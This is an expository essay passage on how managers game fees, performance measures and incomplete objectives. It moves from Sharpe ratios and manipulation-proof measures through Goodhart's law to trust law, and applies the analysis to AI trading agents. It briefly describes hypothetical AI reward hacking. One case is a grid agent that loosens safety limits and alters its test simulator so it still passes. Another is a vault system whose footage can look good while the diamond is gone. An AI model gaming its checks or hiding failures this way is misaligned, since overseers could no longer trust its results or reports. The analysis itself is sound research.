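The family could also require him to put his own money into the fund. Suppose a tenth of the fund is his. The options he sells are fairly priced, so on average he loses nothing on his own share, and he still expects fees on the other nine tenths. He may also be able to cancel his personal exposure with private trades. However, the argument from fair pricing depends heavily on his indifference to risk. If his life savings are in the fund, a 61% chance of losing them is a strong reason to hold back, even if the bet is fair on average.

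Foster and Young consider penalties the most satisfactory remedy in theory. To make a penalty enforceable, the manager has to deposit a sum *D*, which he forfeits if the fund crashes. Let *X* be the product of the yearly factors, which is 2.59 in the ten-year example, and let *F* be the total fee for delivering them. All amounts are relative to what bonds would earn. A skilled manager could have used his talent on the deposit and turned *D* into *DX*, so he accepts the contract only if

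*F* > *D*( *X* − 1 )

The mimic collects *F* with probability 1/*X* and loses *D* otherwise. He accepts if

*F*/*X* > *D*( 1 − 1/*X* )

Multiplying both sides of the second condition by *X* gives the first. With a deposit of $1 million, both managers want a fee of more than about $1.6 million, so any penalty large enough to keep out the mimic also keeps out the skilled manager. This assumes the skilled manager can earn his usual returns on his own money, which isn't true of everyone. A trader whose methods need a large fund or a bank's research staff gives up less by putting money into a deposit.

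The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), calculates how much of the skilled managers' fees unskilled mimics can capture. The amount remains substantial even with postponed bonuses, clawbacks or outright penalties. More broadly, the paper concludes that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled from unskilled managers. This includes schemes with high-water marks, which are calculated from past returns.

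*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* proposes a class of contracts that removes a manager's incentive to fake excess returns. In its model, investors and the manager both learn how good she is by watching her returns, and her advantage shrinks as the fund grows. Removing the incentive to gamble in such a market achieves less than screening out every mimic, but it might be enough for a family that mainly wants its manager not to sell crash insurance.

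Performance fees may also attract better managers, which Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule out. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024), a study of an investment contest, cites a 2003 finding that funds with such fees had higher average risk-adjusted returns than funds without them. But managers can use the same option sales to game many ways of adjusting for risk.

### Why it helps to see the positions

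The 2010 paper makes an exception for clients who can see the manager's positions and strategies. Until the crash, the mimic's returns are identical to the skilled manager's, so a contract that depends only on returns has to pay both the same, but their holdings differ. A family that could see 11 million sold options on its manager's books could work out that it would lose everything if the index fell, and refuse to reward the premiums as if they came from skill. It could also forbid the manager from selling options at all.

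Lo shows that seeing a fund's positions is not always enough to reveal its risk. His second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, owns 500 different shares and sells no options. Lo prints its weekly holdings in one of them over six months. The fund buys more when the price falls and sells when it rises, as a patient bargain hunter might. These trades and the borrowing behind them reproduce the gains and losses from selling a two-year put option on ten million shares. The shares cost $40 at the start and the option's strike price is $25, so the danger is well hidden. To detect it, a client would have to analyse how the holdings change with prices for all 500 shares at once.

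The family therefore needs an estimate of what the fund would lose in a severe fall, and enough information to check it. The fund's past returns are a poor basis for that estimate. Lo calculates that if an event has a true probability of 5% a year, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

### How option sales improve the Sharpe ratio

Even if it leaves the fee alone, the family might hope to recognize the mimic with a better measure of performance. The most common one is the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe developed in 1966:

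*S* = ( average return − safe return ) / standard deviation of returns

The standard deviation measures volatility, so if two managers earn the same return, the one with smaller swings gets a higher Sharpe ratio. Capital Decimation Partners had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.94, about twice the S&P 500's 0.98.

The Sharpe ratio treats an unusually large gain as risk, just like an unusually large loss. Suppose a fund beats the safe return by 5% in each of three years and by 45% in a fourth. Its average excess return is 15%, the standard deviation is 17.3% and the ratio is 0.87. If the manager had thrown away enough of the fourth year's gain to beat the safe return by only 10%, the average would have fallen to 6.25% but the ratio would have risen to 2.9.

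A manager doesn't have to throw the gain away, because he can sell it. By selling call options, which pay their holders if prices rise above a set level, he gives up his largest gains in return for a steady premium. Selling puts brings in further premiums in exchange for rare large losses. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out the combination that gives the highest possible ratio. It involves selling both kinds of option in unequal amounts, which produces regular modest profits and an occasional crash. If a manager can trade on every possible state of the market, the highest ratio *S*\* satisfies

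*S*\*² = Σ ( *q*ᵢ² / *p*ᵢ ) − 1

where *p*ᵢ is the true probability of state *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability that option prices imply. Suppose the only two states are a crash, with a true probability of 1% a month, and no crash. If option prices imply a 3% chance of a crash, the formula gives a ratio of 0.20 a month, or about 0.70 on a yearly scale, to anyone who sells crash insurance. The seller does earn something for bearing the risk, but he needs no talent to earn it.

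Great talent, on the other hand, may not stand out. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the next year. Using American share prices from 1981 to 1999, they had the analyst buy that half and bet against the other. The strategy could never lose, and in a typical industry it returned about 64% a year. But its gains varied from year to year, so its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 even with all the industries combined.

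Investors have lost money by trusting the Sharpe ratio. According to a newspaper account that Goetzmann and colleagues cite, the Dallas hedge fund Integral Investment Management boasted in 1998 that it had the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Its manager, Conrad Seghers, said he could guarantee profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and that the fund could lose money only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30%. Part of the fund's success seems to have come from selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

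### The manipulation-proof measure

The same four economists later designed a measure that such trades cannot be expected to improve. The starting point of Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, which a journal published in 2007, is that an agent has an incentive to game whatever measure the principal uses to judge him. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, writes their measure as

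Θ = 1 / [ (1 − γ) Δ*t* ] × ln [ (1/*T*) Σ *x*ₜ^(1 − γ) ]

Here *T* is the number of periods, Δ*t* is the length of each in years, and *x*ₜ is again the factor by which the fund multiplied the safe return in period *t*. γ sets how strongly the score reacts to losses. Θ can be read as a yearly rate, with continuous compounding. For an investor whose dislike of risk matches γ, a fund with a Θ of 3% did as well as a certain return three percentage points above the safe one.

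When γ is 3, each year adds 1/*x*ₜ² to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower score. A year with a 10% gain adds 0.83, while a year with a 50% loss adds 4.

Two hypothetical funds each run for 20 years, with a safe return of zero to keep the sums simple. The first gains 20% in each of ten years and loses 8% in each of the other ten. The second sells insurance, gains 10% in each of 19 years and loses 55% in the remaining year.

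| | Shares fund | Insurance fund |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return | 6.0% | 6.75% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Θ with γ = 2 | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Θ with γ = 3 | 3.2% | −1.6% |

The insurance fund has the higher Sharpe ratio, but on the new measure with γ at 3, it did worse than holding cash. The result depends heavily on γ, and with γ close to 1 the insurance fund comes out slightly ahead. Goetzmann and colleagues use values of 2 or 3 in their examples, which Maillard places at the low end of the usual estimates of how much people dislike risk. A family that wants security above all might reasonably choose a higher number.

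The measure is "manipulation-proof" only in the sense that a manager with no special information cannot raise his expected score by departing from the benchmark, whether by selling options or by taking more risk after a bad start. This assumes that he trades at fair prices and that the benchmark is the best portfolio for an uninformed investor with the chosen γ. It also assumes that reported returns are true, so valuation tricks that smooth a fund's returns can still improve its score. Maillard notes that Morningstar, the firm behind the star ratings, compares funds with a nearly identical measure.

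The penalty for tail risk can also be small. Maillard simulated returns with different degrees of skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains. With γ at 3 and a monthly volatility of 6%, the deduction for risk is about 0.54% a month when returns are normally distributed. One unit of negative skewness increases that deduction by about 3%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. The penalty grows quickly with volatility and with γ, but it would barely affect a manager who hides moderate tail risk in a low-volatility portfolio.

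Rácz's *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* describes a related check for records that seem too good, called the "doubt ratio". It uses the manipulation-proof measure to calculate the risk aversion implied by a fund's returns. If that level of risk aversion is implausible, there is reason to ask how the manager produced the returns.

### Why a score can work where a fee fails

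Researchers have found a performance measure that nobody can game and have also proved that every fee can be gamed. Both results hold because a score can fall without limit, while a fee cannot fall below zero. If the mimic's fund goes to nothing, *x*ₜ is 0, the sum is infinite and Θ is minus infinity. Any real chance of ruin therefore makes his expected score minus infinity, however good the other years are. His expected fee is the fee for success multiplied by the chance of success, with nothing subtracted for failure. Deposits and penalties do subtract something for failure, but only as much as the manager can pay, and they also deter skilled managers.

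Paying the manager according to Θ would not solve the problem, because his pay still could not fall below zero. He would be paid in the good years and could leave after the crash without sharing the losses.

The family also sees only the score of one particular record, never the expected score. The formula is sound, but it can use only past returns. The insurance fund earned −1.6% with its bad year included. If the bad year had come in year 21 instead of in the first 20, every yearly return on record would have been 10%, and Θ would have been 9.5% a year for any γ.

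### Choosing managers by their record

The problem gets worse when the family chooses among many managers. Suppose 100 managers all report an excess return of 10% a year, but ten are skilled and 90 are mimics. After ten years, the ten skilled managers and about 35 of the mimics have perfect records. A family that picks one of the perfect records at random has a 22% chance of choosing a skilled manager.

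Luck alone produces impressive winners even if nobody sells options. Lo supposes that no fund in a group has any skill, so each one's true Sharpe ratio is zero. In a group of five, the best performer's measured ratio is 1.16 on average. In a group of 30 it is 2.04, higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners. The winner is no more likely than any other fund to come first again.

Skilled managers seem to be rare. *The fair reward problem* (2019) reports a 2010 study by Barras and others, who tried to separate skill from luck in the records of investment funds. They classed 75.4% of the funds as having just enough skill to cover their costs, 24% as having too little and 0.6% as truly skilled. In venture capital, a few huge successes account for much of the total return, which makes any one investor's record even harder to judge. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) points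 out that the best performers could have earned their very high returns by chance. It also cites Korteweg and Sørensen, who found that skill contributes to fund performance, but that performance is so noisy that investors have trouble telling which managers are skilled.

AI traders now compete for attention in the same way. In Alpha Arena, a live contest that the company Nof1 began in October 2025, six language models each traded with $10,000 of real money. If six traders have no skill and their results are independent, the winner's ratio would still average about 1.27 by Lo's method, so finishing first is weak evidence of skill.

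A short contest also rewards different behaviour from a long career. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* notes that professional managers want to keep their clients' money and earn fees on it for many years, a goal that a contest doesn't give its entrants. An entrant who cares only about coming first has the same reason as a fund in Chen and colleagues' tournament to take as much risk as possible from the start. Winning this way shows the opposite of what the family is looking for in a model.

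Longer contests reduce the role of luck, but only slowly. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 a year needs about 16 years of returns before its average excess return is two standard errors above zero, the usual minimum for ruling out luck. Developers replace their models far sooner than that, so much of any long record would come from models other than the one on offer.

Developers can test an agent on old market data instead, but this worsens the selection problem because they can try thousands of versions and keep the one that would have earned the most. *The fair reward problem* describes how the portfolio manager David Leinweber searched a United Nations data disc and found that the best single predictor of the S&P 500 was butter production in Bangladesh. Although he published this as a joke, people contacted him hoping to use it. A language model's training data may also include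 how markets performed during the test period.

Picking versions of an agent by profit can favour hidden tail risk without the developer or the agent intending or knowing it. If the test period contains no crash, versions that sell insurance against one will be among the steadiest earners, and the developer will keep them.

The family can test a software agent in a way it can't test a human manager, by running a copy of it through simulated markets, including crashes that have never occurred, and seeing what the copy was holding when prices began to fall.

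## What happens when the written objective leaves something out

Suppose the family's manager is honest, every price in the account is real and nobody sells crash insurance. The manager can still harm the family if the written objective is incomplete, meaning that it omits something the family cares about. Economists studied this problem in human workers long before computer scientists studied it in AI agents.

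### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

In the model, a worker divides his attention between two activities. He gives *t*₁ to one that nobody can measure and *t*₂ to one that the employer can measure, perhaps with some error. His pay is

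*w* = α*x* + β

where *x* is the measured result of *t*₂, β is a fixed wage and α is the strength of the bonus. What the work costs him depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂. He enjoys working up to a point, so he makes some effort even without a bonus. The employer gains from both activities, but gets nothing if the worker ignores the unmeasured one completely.

Under these assumptions the best bonus is zero. If α is positive, only the measured activity earns him money, so he spends all his time on it. If α is zero, he doesn't mind how he divides his time and is willing to do as the employer asks.

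For example, suppose the family's manager collects the rents on a block of flats and looks after the building, but the family can measure only the rent he collects. The benefit to the family is √(*t*₁*t*₂), where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the weekly hours he spends on each task. On a fixed wage, he is happy to work 40 hours a week and splits them evenly, so the benefit is 20. With a bonus for rent, he works 60 hours and spends them all on collecting it, so the benefit is zero.

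Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse the upkeep of assets, because changes in an asset's value are very hard to measure. If the employer owns the asset, the best contract again pays a fixed wage. If the worker owns it, he bears the cost of neglecting it, so the contract can also give him a strong bonus for output. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit bonus. The family's manager is like the managers of company-owned restaurants, since he looks after assets that belong to someone else. This is a reason to pay him a flat fee even if he can't fake his returns. The family could also split the job, paying one person by results for the tasks it can measure and another a flat fee for the rest.

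The case for a zero bonus depends on the two activities competing for the same attention. In a more general version of the model, effort on one activity can make the other easier. In that case, a bonus for the first encourages both. For example, a manager who studies a company's accounts looking for higher returns is also more likely to notice fraud.

An AI agent doesn't get tired or need a bonus, so competition for attention matters much less. But a dollar of the fund's money spent on one purpose still can't be spent on another.

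### Spending a limited fund on what the family measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that works with limited resources. The principal cares about *L* attributes of the world, and her utility *U* rises with each of them. Each attribute uses resources, so once all the resources are in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy for *U* that covers only some of the attributes, and it increases this proxy step by step, as far as it can.

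Suppose the family cares about two things, long-term growth and a reserve it can draw on in an emergency. Counting in units of $100,000, let *x* be the money in growth investments and *y* the money in the reserve. The whole fund is $10 million, so *x* + *y* can be at most 100. The family's utility is

*U* = ln *x* + ln *y*

so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The family judges the manager on *x* alone. At the start, $1 million is in growth investments, $5 million is in the reserve, and the other $4 million is tied up in an empty building that serves neither purpose.

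| | Growth *x* | Reserve *y* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 50 | 6.21 |
| After selling the building | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| After moving most of the reserve | 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| After moving nearly all of it | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

Selling the building helps the family because the money for growth comes from an idle asset. After that, any more money for growth comes out of the reserve. At (90, 10) the family has lost nearly two thirds of its gain, though it is still better off than at the start. It becomes worse off than at the start when the reserve drops to about $530,000. At (99, 1) the family would have been better off without the manager, even though the figure it uses to judge him has risen at every step.

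Growth was a sensible measure at first. One more unit of *x* adds about 1/*x* to utility and one more unit of *y* adds about 1/*y*, so at the start growth mattered five times as much as the reserve. At (50, 50) they matter equally, and at (90, 10) the reserve matters nine times as much. Growth became a bad measure because the manager increased it so much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy built from the attributes that matter most at the margin leads to real improvement, but only near the starting point and only if the agent doesn't waste resources.

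Their main theorem concerns what happens further on. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low. If the agent keeps raising an incomplete proxy, the principal eventually ends up at or below *u*, provided that two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.
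- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The theorem holds for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers, and for any optimization method. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, an agent can raise some incomplete proxy to its limit while the principal's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The first condition holds in the example because utility falls without limit as either *x* or *y* approaches zero. It would fail if the family's utility were the sum of the two amounts, since (99, 1) would then be as good as (50, 50) and moving the reserve would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it is enough for utility and resource use each to be a sum of separate terms, for each unit of any attribute to use at least some minimum amount of resources, and for the benefit of another unit, relative to the resources it uses, to shrink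 towards zero as the attribute grows.

The second condition matters because an omission is dangerous only if the omitted thing can fall far enough to cause harm. If a rule required the manager to keep at least $1 million in reserve, he would have to stop at (90, 10), and the family would still be better off than at the start.

The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes the proxy as far as it can and that the proxy never changes. It doesn't predict how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either preventing the agent from changing what the proxy omits or letting the principal revise the proxy along the way. Each remedy removes one of the model's assumptions.

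### When a proxy stops helping and when it does harm

The model *M* = *G* + ξ from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also applies when managers choose among many possible investments. Anything the objective omits becomes part of the error ξ. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak if choosing more strictly by the measure eventually stops helping, and strong if it becomes harmful. Which one occurs depends on the tails of the distributions of *G* and ξ.

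| Goal | Error | Effect of choosing ever more strictly by the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, though the correlation with the measure very slowly fades |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average for no selection at all |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
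| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The measure and the goal become negatively correlated |
| Unbounded below | Tail thickest where the goal is worst | The goal can fall without limit |

The negative correlation arises because the larger the error an investment needs to pass the manager's cutoff, the further that error exceeds the minimum needed, on average. If the probability density of the error falls in proportion to 1/ξ⁴, errors above a large threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. Suppose the manager considers only investments that measure at least 60 points above average. An investment that is really 20 points above average needs an error of at least 40 to qualify. Such errors average 60, so it measures 80 on average when it qualifies. An investment that is really only 10 points above average needs an error of at least 50. Those errors average 75, so it measures 85 on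 average and looks like the better choice.

The harm is limited if the true goal is bounded and the error in the written objective is independent of it. When the required score is extremely high, almost every investment that meets it does so because of a huge error unrelated to its quality. The manager's investments are then of average quality, as if he had chosen at random. The family loses the benefit of his selection, which is a much smaller loss than losing its fortune.

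The paper's unlimited-loss result requires the error to depend on the goal. In its example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest at the worst levels. Something similar could happen with private funds, since a fund in trouble may have the most reason to overstate its holdings.

A high correlation between measure and goal gives less protection than one might expect. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, the paper suggests that it may be harmful to select less than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But this guide can be far too cautious when the goal also follows a power law. In one such calculation, the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, so the guide would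 have put the limit at about the top 0.4%, but harm appeared only at around the top one in four million.

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. That assumption fails in the family's example, where putting more into growth drains the reserve. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the two are related.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know in advance where further optimization becomes harmful, because they can't describe the gap between the measure and the goal mathematically. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far developers optimize it. They also think the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, since the milder outcomes require narrow conditions. Their point about not knowing where the danger begins is persuasive,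 but not knowing how heavy-tailed the gap is doesn't show that it is heavy-tailed. The way these systems learn is better evidence for concern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to train its evaluator, and for those outputs the evaluator's score stops tracking quality.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

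Adding the reserve to the family's objective would solve the problem in the example, but the objective might still leave out other things. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information an objective must contain before it is safe to give to a very capable agent. The paper studies consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The family's instruction to reach $20 million is one. The agent in the paper's model knows how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

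Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value to the designer is below a threshold *V*†, which lies between two other values, *V*₀ and *V̄*. *V*₀ is the best that an agent can expect to achieve if it knows nothing about the world or about what the designer wants. Such an agent is usually useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. *V̄* is the best that a capable agent can expect to achieve for the designer when it maximizes an objective unrelated to her wishes. They have in mind settings where *V̄* is close to zero and *V*₀ is well above it, because a capable agent might rearrange the world to suit the wrong objective. The threshold can be as high as *V*₀, so "catastrophe" can include results only slightly worse than those of a useless agent.

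Their first theorem states that, to avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain at least

(1/*p*) × *D*( *V*† ‖ *V̄* + σ̄/2 )

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value when the agent pursues the unrelated objective. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied here to two biased coins with those chances of heads.

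The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. Any single good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so she needs something like a list of about 1/*p* good outcomes so that the agent can probably reach one.

If *V*† is 0.5 and *V̄* + σ̄/2 is 0.001, then *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an AI agent that maintains an energy grid's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their estimate of the size of each entry seems too high. By their own analysis, *D* depends on how rare good outcomes are, and the full length of a description is only an upper limit on *D*. Specifying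 an acceptable outcome would take terabytes only if almost no outcomes were acceptable.

In the grid example, the objective counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger them and then alter the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks once she had thought of them, but she would have to anticipate every other trick too.

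The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of the others. It also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption as a limitation, and their second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are unrelated. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that *p* would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

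That argument works poorly for a manager who can only buy and sell securities. Many similar outcomes fit the description "The family still has about $10 million in government bonds", and a capable manager can almost always reach one of them. *p* is then close to 1, and with the figures above the theorem requires only about 4 bits. But if an AI agent can also write to people, hire them or change software, the family could still have its $10 million in bonds in very different states of the world, some of them terrible, so the outcomes no longer belong in one group.

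The paper's third result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Even with an objective that contains very little information, an agent can do better than *V*₀ if the agent is held close enough to uninformed behaviour. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable objective and degree of restraint exist, but not how to find them.

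Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that the AI industry's current methods produce, but they concede that AI systems in use are often no longer learning and do not explicitly maximize an objective. They also say that most known examples of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its objective, are benign.

### How well these models describe an asset manager

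Some of the things the family might leave out compete with the balance. A reserve usually earns less than shares, insurance costs money, and repairs reduce this year's income. The models of competing tasks and limited resources fit these cases well. The first million of the reserve probably matters far more to the family than the fifth, as the condition of diminishing benefits requires.

Other omitted goals hardly compete with increasing the balance. The family may want clear reports, privacy and careful handling of passwords, which take an AI agent very little effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover these goals, because it assumes that every attribute uses up resources. The agent has almost no reason to sacrifice them, but no reason to protect them either, like the robot that knocks over the vase. The family can easily fix this by asking for them. Increasing the balance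 can even serve some omitted goals. For example, a manager who avoids needless trading costs increases the balance and also satisfies a family that dislikes waste.

One omission can still do harm even if the others are harmless. If the family leaves ten things out of the objective and only one of them, the reserve, conflicts with growth, the manager still has a reason to drain the reserve.

How much a manager can harm what the objective leaves out depends partly on his powers. A fund that cannot borrow or sell options can lose no more than it holds, so its balance cannot fall without limit as in the theorems. Losing everything would still defeat the purpose of a family that wants security, and a manager who can borrow in the family's name can also leave it in debt.

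The assumption that the agent pursues the proxy to its limit holds better for an instruction to earn as much as possible than for a value target. If the family in the example had asked for $6 million in growth investments, the manager could have stopped at (60, 40), where utility is 7.78, almost as high as at (50, 50). A target of $9.5 million would have left the family slightly worse off than at the start. A modest target can therefore limit the damage from an omission, as long as the manager can reach it without gambling.

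## Preserving the asset as the goal

The family could drop the $20 million target and tell its manager not to lose what it already has, which is closer to the security the family wants. But a manager can preserve what the family has in one sense and lose it in another. The instruction could refer to a particular house or painting, a sum of $10 million, what that sum will buy, the income it can support, or the family's freedom to decide later what to do with it.

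### Guarding a particular thing

Keeping one object safe can be a hard goal, even though it looks like the simplest of these because the object is either there or it isn't. The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, shows the difficulty with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out a series whose predicted footage looks good to people.

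Usually the footage shows a diamond because the diamond is still there. But a thief could take it and put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage would look just as good, so a search for actions that lead to good footage wouldn't rule out ones that let this happen.

The system's internal model may well show that the diamond is gone, since it has to account for the theft to predict the footage. The system could be trained to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", but people can check its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a system that answers from its own model of the vault gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The answers differ when the footage is misleading, which is when the family needs the truth. Extra cameras make it harder to produce misleading footage, but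 a more capable system could still do it. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, and they found a counterexample to each one they considered.

Clients check on a fund through its account statement, much as they might check on a physical asset through a camera. A manager who can falsify the statement can fake preservation as easily as growth, and perhaps more easily, since an unchanged balance attracts fewer questions than a doubled one.

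Keeping a particular asset can also be a poor way to keep its value. If the family's whole fortune is in shares of the company its grandfather founded, a manager who preserves the shares leaves the family exposed to the failure of one business. American law on charitable funds therefore leans towards selling. NCCUSL's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), a model law written by a body of lawyers for the American states, normally requires a charity to diversify. It also requires the charity to review donated property within a reasonable time and decide whether to keep it.

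### The prudent man and the prudent investor

If the family cares about the money rather than any particular asset, it might ask for investments that cannot lose money. An American court concluded in 1830 that no such investments exist.

Judge Samuel Putnam wrote the opinion in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*. A man had left $50,000 in trust. His widow was to live on the income, and the college and the hospital were to receive the principal afterwards. The trustees invested in shares of manufacturing companies. The shares lost value, and the college and the hospital asked the court to make the trustees pay for the loss. They argued that such shares were unsafe because they put the principal at risk.

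Putnam replied that the same was true of everything else the trustees could have bought. A bank can fail when the merchants who owe it money go bankrupt. The government's credit had been badly damaged at the end of the last war. Land changes in value, and the owner's title may turn out to be bad even after a careful search. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard," he wrote. If trustees had to make good every loss, no prudent person would agree to be one.

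The court therefore asked trustees to act carefully, but not to guarantee the result. A trustee must observe how prudent and intelligent people manage their own money when investing for the long term rather than speculating, and must consider both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital. This became known as the prudent man rule. The rule does give the capital some protection. Putnam said it would have been wrong to buy shares in a company that paid large dividends but was due to close around the time the widow was likely to die, because nothing would be left for the college and the hospital. Buying lottery tickets would also have been wrong, even if the dead man had been lucky with them.

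Later courts and legislatures made the rule stricter than Putnam had. They judged each investment separately, so a trustee could be at fault for one risky holding in a portfolio that was safe as a whole, and some states listed the investments a trustee could make. Under the prudent investor rule, courts judge each holding by its role in the whole portfolio. A leading restatement of trust law adopted this rule in 1992, and a uniform act followed in 1994. By 2006, 43 jurisdictions had enacted the act, according to NCCUSL.

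Judging a portfolio as a whole instead of item by item matters to a family that wants security. A portfolio of only government bonds easily passes an item-by-item test, but inflation can ruin all of it at once. Adding some shares may make the portfolio safer, even though each share is riskier than a bond.

### A floor set in dollars

A family that doesn't trust its manager's judgement might prefer a fixed floor. US law once imposed one on charitable endowments, which are gifts that a charity may not spend all at once. A uniform act of 1972, which 47 jurisdictions enacted, called the floor "historic dollar value" and defined it as the sum of all the gifts to a fund, each valued on the day the donor gave it. A charity could spend gains above the floor if that was prudent, but could never spend the fund below it.

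Inflation erodes such a floor. If the family's manager keeps the fund at exactly $10 million through 25 years of 3% inflation, he has obeyed the floor, but the money buys only about 48% of what it did at the start. To preserve its purchasing power, he would need $20.9 million by then, which is slightly more than the figure in the family's original instruction, although he would have 25 years to reach it instead of ten.

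The floor therefore gave old gifts the least protection. If a $10 million gift had kept pace with prices for 25 years and grown to $20.9 million, the charity could spend $10.9 million without going below the floor, provided it could defend the spending as prudent. A charity that received $10 million just before markets fell by 30% could spend none of the remaining $7 million, even if it had urgent needs.

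NCCUSL's drafters gave three reasons for abolishing the floor in the 2006 act:

- The date that fixes the floor is arbitrary. A donor who dies at the top of the market sets a much higher floor than one who dies a year later.
- After many years the figure means little, and a charity that treats it as the only limit may spend too much.
- The 1972 act didn't make clear what a charity should do with an "underwater" fund, one whose value has dropped below the floor.

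Advisers disagreed about whether a charity could go on spending interest and dividends from an underwater fund. Some charities concluded that they could, which gave them a reason to buy assets that paid a high income and grew slowly. A charity that kept investing for growth might be unable to spend anything for several years. Most donors would have disliked either result.

Like a value target, a floor can tempt a manager to gamble if the family will dismiss him for ending the year below it.

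The 2006 act replaced the floor with a duty to spend what is prudent. A charity must consider how long the fund should last, its purposes, the economy, inflation, expected returns, the charity's other resources and its investment policy. The act is based on the assumption that someone who creates an endowment wants it to keep its purchasing power. States could add a presumption that it is imprudent to spend more than 7% of a fund's value in one year, with that value averaged over at least three years. The drafters didn't much like this option because a fixed percentage doesn't adjust for changes in inflation.

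The financial crisis arrived while states were still switching to the new act. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to McGuireWoods' *The New Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2008), a law firm's bulletin of 3 November. Elsewhere the old floor still applied. In March 2009, the North Carolina Symphony could not spend any of its $6.9 million endowment, according to WordDisk's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act*, an encyclopedia entry. The CAIA Association's *From UMIFA to UPMIFA* (2016) reports that charities in this position had to find other money to keep operating.

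Goodwin's *Massachusetts Passes Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2009) reports that Massachusetts dropped both the floor and its own 7% presumption in 2009. By late October of that year, the number of states with the new act or a variation of it had risen to 42, according to Robinson Bradshaw's *Navigating the New Endowment Landscape Under UPMIFA and FAS 117-1*. Eight of these states might have changed their laws even without the crisis, since McGuireWoods had found bills pending in eight states before the worst of it was over. But the crisis showed lawmakers that a literal floor restricts spending when a fund's value falls below it.

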